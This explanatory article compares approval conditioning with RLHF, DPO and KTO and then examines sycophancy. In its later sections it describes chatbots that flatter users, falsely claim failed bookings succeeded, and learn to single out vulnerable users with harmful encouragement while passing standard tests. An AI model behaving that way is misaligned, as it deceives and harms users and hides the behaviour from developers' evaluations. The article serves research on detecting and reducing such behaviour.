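Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of the success of DPO, offline PPO and KTO to their resemblance to human biases. This explanation is hard to confirm. By default, KTO weights gains and losses equally, whereas people give losses more weight. The researchers also acknowledge that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money.

KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In a human evaluation with Mistral 7B, raters preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for the DPO model. Using one answer per prompt instead of pairs removed 72% of the training data, but KTO still won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 65.2% on the full data and 60.0% for DPO.

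For a developer with a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, KTO is a serious alternative to conditioning. Regardless of quality, it may also matter that a KTO model has no approval label that a developer could adjust or an attacker could set to "bad".

### A study in which conditioning matched PPO

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) got a much better result from conditioning. Working at NVIDIA with an 8-billion-parameter model, they trained a reward model on human comparisons from Open Assistant and Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used it to score about 100,000 responses, then rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For conditioning, they wrote the score into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place.

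The comparison covers conditioning on approval labels, filtering, reward-weighted regression and PPO. GPT-4 rated answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column gives the computing time in hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
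| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Hu and colleagues found that conditioning and PPO scored almost the same, but conditioning took about 9% of PPO's computing time. People who ranked the answers also placed the two methods about equal at the top. PPO was slow mainly because it had to generate 100,000 responses and because parts of the system sat idle waiting for others. The researchers note that they hadn't fully optimised their PPO system, so a better one would narrow the gap in computing time.

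The comparisons with filtering and reward-weighted regression are weaker evidence for conditioning than they look, because both baselines favored high-scoring responses only weakly. Filtering kept every response with an above-average score, which is far less selective than keeping the top tenth. Reward-weighted regression used β = 5, and most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so a response at the top of that range counted only 2.7 times as much as one at the bottom.

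The judging had weaknesses too. GPT-4 read all five answers in one prompt, and the conditioned model's answer comes first in the published template. GPT-4 was instructed to disregard the order, but order can still affect a language model's judgments. The human evaluation covered richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not truthfulness.

One published example shows why that omission matters. The question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model answered about 200 million and cited a report. The PPO model answered about 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one answer must be badly wrong, but GPT-4 gave them 9 and 7 points respectively, and its explanation counted the cited report in favour of the first.

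### Why the verdicts differ

Model size accounts for much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested only an 8-billion-parameter model, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found no significant gaps below 13 billion. The studies also used different baselines. Hu and colleagues didn't test DPO, and they describe PPO as unstable and hard to tune, so their PPO model may have been easier to match than a well-tuned one. Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't test ordinary PPO with a reward model and new samples.

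The two studies also labeled answers differently. In the KTO study, the better answer in each pair got the good token and the other got the bad token, even if both were poor or both were excellent. Hu and colleagues' reward model scored each answer separately, so their labels could distinguish a narrow win from a wide one. The scores were evidently comparable enough across prompts to be useful.

Hu and colleagues could also ask for more than the better of two answers by requesting a score of 5.0, twice the top of the range that contained most of their data. They report that this worked better than staying inside that range, though they give no evaluation scores for other settings. This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can respond sensibly to a request for an unusually high score. When asked how to improve time management, the model gave a useful list at 5.0, a vague question at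 0.0 and an unrelated request for computer code at −5.0.

Their chatbots also chose the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. This can help conditioning, because a modest change in probability is enough to make a better answer the most probable one. If the conditional model in the A-and-B example always gave its most probable answer, it would give A every time, as the DPO model would.

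Two other differences could have shifted the results in the same direction. Hu and colleagues trained their conditioned model with a learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the DPO default that Ethayarajh and colleagues cite for a model of that size. Their judges also rewarded detail, whereas GPT-4's instructions in the KTO study included conciseness as a criterion.

On this evidence, conditioning is about as good as RLHF and preference training on models up to about 8 billion parameters, and probably worse on larger ones. NVIDIA's later HelpSteer2 experiments fit this pattern, since PPO or DPO beat SteerLM 2.0 on three of four benchmarks. But the only significant differences between plain conditioning and the other methods come from one study of two Llama models released in 2023, and that study may have trained conditioning with poor settings.

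### Conditioning combined with preference pairs

A developer can combine conditioning with preference training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* by putting a requested score into DPO's input.

They wanted to fix a weakness in DPO, which uses only how the two answers in each pair rank. If one answer deserves 9 out of 10 and the other 8, DPO still trains the model to avoid the second. If the answers deserve 1 and 0, it trains the model to produce the first, although both are terrible.

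The method turns each pair of answers into two training examples. Suppose the answers scored 9 and 8. In the first example, the prompt includes an instruction to write a response that scores 9, and the first answer is preferred. In the second, the instruction is to write one that scores 8, and the second answer is preferred. DPO then trains the model on both examples. When the chatbot is in use, the developer instructs it to write responses that score 10.

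This gives the model a much stronger incentive to use the label than ordinary conditioning does, where the label lowers the loss only slightly. A change to the model that ignores the requested score can improve one example only by making the reversed one worse, so the average loss can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69, unless the model uses the score.

Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. The table shows results for two of the models they trained. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a chatbot's answers to a reference model's, correcting for length.

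| Training | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released chatbot) | 20.9 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO with scores, half the prompts | 29.6 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| DPO with scores, all prompts | 31.2 | 30.1 | 59.3 | 43.9 |

Ordinary DPO barely improved results on AlpacaEval and worsened them on Arena-Hard. Adding the scores gave the best result in every column. The third row rules out the doubled number of examples as the cause of the gain, because it uses as many examples as ordinary DPO and only half the prompts.

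The gain does not depend on GPT-4's scores either. In another test on Qwen2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO, then scored each answer by how much its probability had changed and used those scores to train the original chatbot again. This method used only the preference data and still reached 32.6 on AlpacaEval. A developer who has only human comparisons could use the same method.

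They also checked whether DPO discards good answers. On test data, DPO made rejected answers with scores above 5 much less probable. The drop was much smaller when the prompt included the scores.

The value of keeping rejected answers depends on how reliable the judge is. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write five responses to each prompt and took the best and worst according to a reward model. With a small, unreliable reward model, DPO scored 41.8 on AlpacaEval. Adding examples that request the better answer's score raised this to 44.7, and also adding examples that request the worse answer's score raised it to 48.2. With a much stronger reward model, the first kind of example alone raised the score from 42.3 to 48.7. Human ratings are noisy, so a chatbot developer would probably benefit from using both.

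KTO did worse than DPO in this setting, scoring 33.1. The KTO figure came from another group's experiments on the same model and data, so small differences in training may have contributed to the gap. The best and worst of five answers are usually easy to tell apart, so the result also fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' expectation that DPO does better when preferences contain little noise.

In the study, DPO with scores achieved a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SteerLM, which uses conditioning alone, when both started from the same SFT model and used the same UltraFeedback data. This suggests that labels work better with a loss that contrasts two answers than with ordinary next-token training. However, language models both scored the training data and judged these benchmarks, and the gains on academic tests were much smaller. Compared with ordinary DPO, adding scores raised the average across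 six academic tests by less than a point for four of five models and slightly lowered it for the fifth.

### Evidence since 2025

More recent studies of conditioning have mostly tested tasks other than dialogue. Luo and colleagues compared it with GRPO on mathematics and general reasoning, and Li and colleagues compared it with PPO on toxicity and programming. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) trained dialogue models but compared only PPO and DPO. None of these studies tests approval conditioning on a current dialogue model, so how it compares with today's RLHF is still an open question.

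Training practice has also changed, which makes the older results less relevant. A model conditioned on a fixed log learns from the responses of whichever chatbots produced that log, while a model trained with online methods learns from its own current responses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) states that online methods such as GRPO generally perform better than offline ones such as DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that preference data is more useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, because each model has its own writing patterns. It adds that the need for such data is not well documented, although reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 describe several rounds of training.

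A fair modern test would therefore train the conditioned model on new responses too. This could matter a great deal, since Luo and colleagues' model matched GRPO in mathematics only after it trained on its own answers. However, online conditioning would lose much of its efficiency advantage.

### Cost, stability and variety

The table compares the requirements of each method in its usual form.

| Method | Models in memory | New responses during training | Feedback needed |
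|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on fixed data | 1 | No | A rating for each response |
| KTO | 2 | No | A rating for each response |
| DPO | 2 | No | Pairs of responses to the same prompt |
| DPO with scores | 2 | No | Pairs, with a score for each response |
| PPO | 4 | Yes | Judgements to train a reward model |

KTO and DPO need a second model, a frozen copy of the starting model. PPO needs that copy, the reward model and a critic, which predicts future reward and trains alongside the chatbot. With a common optimiser, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and a frozen model takes about 2. If each model has 8 billion parameters, conditioning needs about 128 gigabytes, DPO or KTO 144 and PPO 288, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Conditioning therefore saves little memory compared with DPO and KTO. It also saves less compared with GRPO than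 with PPO, because GRPO needs no critic.

A bigger practical difference is that conditioning and KTO can train on a log of single ratings, while DPO needs pairs of answers in which a person or a reward model has picked the better one.

Conditioning on fixed data is also the easiest method to keep stable, because it uses the same loss as SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO models that skipped SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. Their offline PPO was sensitive to its settings, though less so than ordinary RLHF. KTO is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the weight on good examples lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%.

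Yoshida and colleagues found that PPO's effects could depend heavily on the starting model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Japanese chatbots to improve twelve qualities, such as empathy and trustworthiness, one at a time. The reward model was trained on people's ratings of 1,600 conversations. PPO made one chatbot's responses sound more natural to a human rater for nine of the twelve qualities, but made the other's less natural for ten. In the worst case, training the chatbot to make conversation easy to continue raised perplexity from 22 to 914, meaning the new responses were extremely improbable under the original model. DPO avoided this collapse and gave better results overall.

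There is little direct evidence on how varied the answers are. The comparisons between conditioning and other methods mainly measured quality, and Hu and colleagues' chatbots each produced only one answer per prompt. In theory, conditioning should preserve more variety. In the example with answers A and B, the conditional model gives the less popular answer 40% of the time, while the optimal DPO model gives it less than 2% of the time. The extra variety helps when both answers are good, as with two gift ideas, but hurts when the less popular one is wrong.

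A poor reward model can also reduce variety by rewarding bland answers. Yoshida and colleagues' reward model gave high scores to replies such as "Yes" and "I think it's good", which sound natural in almost any conversation. They suspect that this is why their PPO models produced so many of them. Conditioning on the same scores would also favour these replies, but on fixed data it could make them more common only up to the 1/q limit, whereas PPO can keep increasing their frequency as long as the reward outweighs the KL penalty.

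## What goes wrong when approval is the target

Replies like "Yes" score well because nobody objects to them. Others score well because people like them when they shouldn't. A rating records how an answer seemed to one person at the time. That person may know little about the subject or want a particular answer, and usually hasn't yet seen the results of following the advice. The log therefore records a thumbs up for bad medical advice the same way as one for good advice.

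RLHF, preference training and conditioning all make approved answers more common, which can include answers that only seem good. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### A small bonus for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, which also supplied training data for SteerLM and for the conditional models in the KTO study. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these features which answer the human rater had preferred. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

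Raters were slightly more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. This was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

One round of conditioning would only copy this bias, but DPO can magnify it, as in the example with answers A and B. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters prefer the agreeing one 56% of the time. If the starting model gives both equally often, the optimal DPO model with β = 0.1 gives the agreeing answer 92% of the time.

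Sharma and colleagues also showed how sycophantic the chatbots of 2023 were. When a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The evidence that reward optimisation had caused this sycophancy was mixed. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

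More recent work suggests that sycophancy doesn't require reward optimisation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model through SFT and preference training to release. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

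If a model already backs down too easily after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then imitation can teach this habit. Approval conditioning is also a form of imitation, so it can teach the habit too. When the training log comes from chatbots that back down too easily, the habit is in the data before anyone rates an answer, and conditioning on "good" removes it only if raters dislike it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

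Tests like these check whether a model changes its answer, but not how the answer looks to the user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating human perception. This gap is serious for approval labels because they record perceived quality.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured people's reactions directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, after first testing 11 language models on requests for personal advice. On 3,027 general questions, human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases, and the models did so 47% more often, which appears to mean 47 percentage points. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models told the poster that they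 were not in the wrong.

Two randomised experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute in which the Reddit voters had judged the user to be wrong. Each then read an AI answer that either took the user's side or agreed with the voters. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to affirm the participant's actions and another not to. The table shows how average scores changed with the affirming version.

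| Participants' response | Reading about a dispute | Discussing their own |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they (or the user) were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again.

These ratings resemble those in a chatbot's log, because each participant rated one kind of answer without seeing the alternative. In the first experiment, the answers that contradicted the voters got higher ratings. Many raters would still have marked down a flattering answer, since a 9% difference in average ratings leaves plenty of overlap. But the affirming answers also made people surer that they were right, which probably made the answers look better, so an answer can raise its own approval rate by changing the rater's mind.

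The version published in *Science* had three experiments and 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference. Making the delivery more neutral while keeping the advice the same also had no effect, as co-author Cinoo Lee explained in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The harm came from what the AI told people about their actions, and a model can say the same thing in a cool tone, so a style label such as "not too warm" is unlikely to control sycophancy.

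### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

OpenAI trained its chatbots by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update that made the chatbot more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the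 thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the update doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did by itself.

Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive user response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

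Such trials used thumbs ratings as one measure, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. A developer of an approval-conditioned chatbot could make the same mistake by training on users' ratings and then choosing the label setting that users rate most highly.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. If the model had been conditioned on the thumbs rating as one label among several, OpenAI could have stopped requesting a thumbs up without replacing the model. That would have been quicker, though it wouldn't have removed any sycophancy already common in the training data.

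### High ratings for harmful conversations

Anthropic has since examined how its users rate conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that a chatbot might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

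The researchers then applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs up more often than the average interaction. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so an unusually popular topic doesn't seem to explain the result.

Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's moral judgement or sent a message it had written, and that this had gone badly. These users often expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

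This study provides weaker evidence of causation than Cheng's experiments. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the other replies and not the harmful one. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who choose to rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large samples. Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common as the samples grew. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for these answers, but it didn't counteract it either. A developer would probably get safer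 labels from such a model than from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but on these prompts the labels would do little to discourage disempowering answers.

### Targeting the easily influenced

In the studies so far, people rewarded answers that chatbots already gave. A chatbot that repeatedly trains on ratings of its replies can also learn new ways to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this using language models to play the users and rate the replies. The chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already received safety training. It repeatedly held conversations and then trained on the ratings with KTO.

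In one scenario, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The chatbot had almost never encouraged such behavior before training, but learned to within a few rounds.

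The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users respond this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem.

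The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users' ratings to reward harm. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if a small share of real people rate answers this way.

In principle, conditioning on approval wouldn't prevent a model from targeting vulnerable users with harmful replies, because Bayes' rule applies to each prompt separately. Suppose 1% of replies encourage a harmful plan and the rest are cautious. Vulnerable users approve of 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the cautious ones, while other users approve of 10% of the harmful replies and 70% of the cautious ones. If the model can tell the two groups apart, conditioning on "good" raises the share of harmful replies to vulnerable users from 1% to 2.9% and lowers it to 0.14% for everyone else. After five rounds of retraining, each matching the conditioned distribution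 exactly, vulnerable users get a harmful reply 71% of the time. The result doesn't depend on how many vulnerable users there are, although a real network needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

Williams and colleagues also report similar results from preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration. Expert iteration usually means repeatedly fine-tuning a model on the best of its own outputs, which is a form of filtering. In theory, filtering has the same target as conditioning on "good", so these runs are the nearest evidence on what repeated approval conditioning would do. They suggest that it would teach manipulation too.

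### The case for an ordinary high score

Conditioning arguably still exploits raters less than RLHF does. RLHF steers a chatbot towards whatever scores best, including any trick that fools raters. If a developer asks an approval-conditioned model for a high score that ordinary good answers regularly get, the model should mostly produce such answers. It should also keep more of their variety than RLHF does.

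A simple example shows when this works. Suppose the scores of honest answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 1,000 uses a trick that fools raters, and the scores of these answers have the same standard deviation but a mean of 4. The next table shows how often a perfectly trained model would use the trick when asked for an answer with exactly a given score.

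| Requested score | Honest answers that score at least this much | Share of outputs using the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 75% |

Requesting a score of 2 is safe, but requesting a 4 mostly produces answers that use the trick. If the developer instead uses RLHF with the score as the reward and β = 0.5, the chatbot's honest answers average a score of 2, but 75% of all its answers use the trick. Conditioning on a score of 2 does far better because it avoids answers that score well above 2, while RLHF gives them extra weight.

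This protection depends on how the developer defines the label. If the label covers every score above 2 rather than exactly 2, the share of tricks rises from 0.1% to about 4%, because the label now includes the suspiciously high scores. A thumbs up works like this broader label, since people give it both to answers they ought to like and to answers they like too much. The safer version therefore needs numeric scores and a request with an upper limit. Hu and colleagues instead requested a score far above most of their data.

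The argument is also much weaker for flattery than for rare tricks. Flattery is common, and people rate it only somewhat higher than honest advice. Suppose half of all answers flatter the user and score half a standard deviation higher on average. If the developer requests a score of 1, 59% of the outputs flatter, rising to 71% at 2 and 80% at 3. Requesting a lower score helps a little, but no reasonable setting avoids the problem, because many flattering answers have ordinary scores.

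In both calculations, exploitation grows with the requested score. Repeated rounds, as in Marks's scheme, have the same effect even if each request seems modest. If the highest-scoring answers are manipulative, any method that keeps raising the score will eventually produce them.

Variety helps when someone can recognise the best of several drafts. But if the user chooses the draft, their preferences shape the result again. Suppose a quarter of a chatbot's drafts are flattering and wrong, and the user sees five drafts and always picks a flattering one if there is one. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the five is flattering, so the user ends up with a wrong answer about three times as often as with a single draft. Variety is also less useful for an AI that acts in the world, where one good plan may be worth more than several different ones.

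Conditioning also makes the network's task harder, since it has to learn what answers look like at every rating. A model that learns this poorly may respond weakly to the label, which makes it less sycophantic but also less helpful. A fair test of safety should therefore compare models that are equally good at the task.

### The missing test

Luo and colleagues' mathematics experiment comes close to such a comparison. Their model trained on comments was as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, but the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave it lower scores. The GRPO model may therefore have learned to raise its scores in ways unrelated to accuracy.

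However, this is only indirect evidence about overoptimisation, because GRPO's extra points did no measurable harm. The judge also had no feelings to flatter and no stake in the answer. Mathematics has right answers, which limit how far a model can get by pleasing the judge, while personal advice often has no such check.

The lower scores may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers conditioned their model on a favourable comment drawn at random from a pool, whereas GRPO optimised the score directly. A model conditioned on many kinds of praise won't necessarily reach the highest score, whether or not it exploits the judge.

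No published study seems to have tested an approval-conditioned chatbot for sycophancy. The experiments on SteerLM, OpenChat, Chain of Hindsight and ALT measured helpfulness, toxicity or general preference, and several used judges that might reward agreement. A basic test of sycophancy would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train one model by conditioning and others by DPO and RLHF on the same human ratings, choose versions that independent experts find equally helpful, and count how often each gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

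Approval conditioning, unlike the other methods, also lets researchers ask the same model for "good" and "bad" answers and compare how often each kind flatters the user. If the "good" answers flatter more often, the raters probably rewarded flattery. A developer could run this check before using the ratings for anything else.

### Changing what the label records

The most direct remedy is to collect better labels, for example by asking for the rating later. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest training on long-term outcomes, and their data give some reason for hope, since users rated conversations poorly once they regretted what they had done. A rating collected a month later would catch regrets that came after the conversation.

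Delaying the rating wouldn't help people who never discover the mistake. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still held it, and Cheng's participants left the conversation more certain that they were right. Later ratings are also noisier. For example, whether a couple is still together after a month depends on much more than one piece of advice, and conditioning works poorly when outcomes depend on luck. Few users would answer a follow-up question. A developer could train a label predictor on the delayed ratings that do arrive and use it to relabel the whole log, which would average out some of the luck.

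Another remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. The Reddit voters in Cheng's study had nothing to gain from being told the poster was right, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed something its users had not. Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters have a further advantage because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses.

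Outside raters need to know the subject or have time to check the facts. In the 2023 study, people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Experts are expensive, and even they may not know whether an answer solved the user's problem.

A language model can check far more answers than people can, but it may miss subtle harm. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into the training. In the therapy scenario, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the model's results on public safety tests.

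The remedy best suited to conditioning is to label accuracy and approval separately. The developer can then request an answer that is both accurate and well liked. Suppose users approve of a clear, correct answer 50% of the time and a flattering, wrong one 90% of the time. A fact-checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the two judgements are independent for each kind of answer, the correct answer gets both labels 45% of the time and the wrong one 18%. Each round of conditioning on both labels therefore favours the correct answer, whereas conditioning on approval alone favours the wrong one.

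This works only while the checker catches the flattering answer often enough. If the checker passed that answer more than half the time, the answer would earn both labels more often than the correct one, and repeated rounds would make it more common. Among different flattering answers, training would favour those that passed the checker most often. Much the same happened in the booking scenario, where the filter removed the lie and left the subtler manipulation.

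A developer may be able to check answers for accuracy with an existing preference model. In the 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 preference model less sycophantic by giving it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When they used this version to choose the best of several answers, the results were more truthful than with the ordinary preference model. A developer could produce accuracy labels the same way, though the model would still get some facts wrong.

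Accurate answers that users also like may be scarce on the questions where sycophancy matters most, such as whether the user has treated a friend badly. On those questions, a developer could request accuracy and leave out the approval label, provided that some training examples had no approval label. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has separate scores for correctness and helpfulness, so researchers could begin testing this without collecting new ratings.
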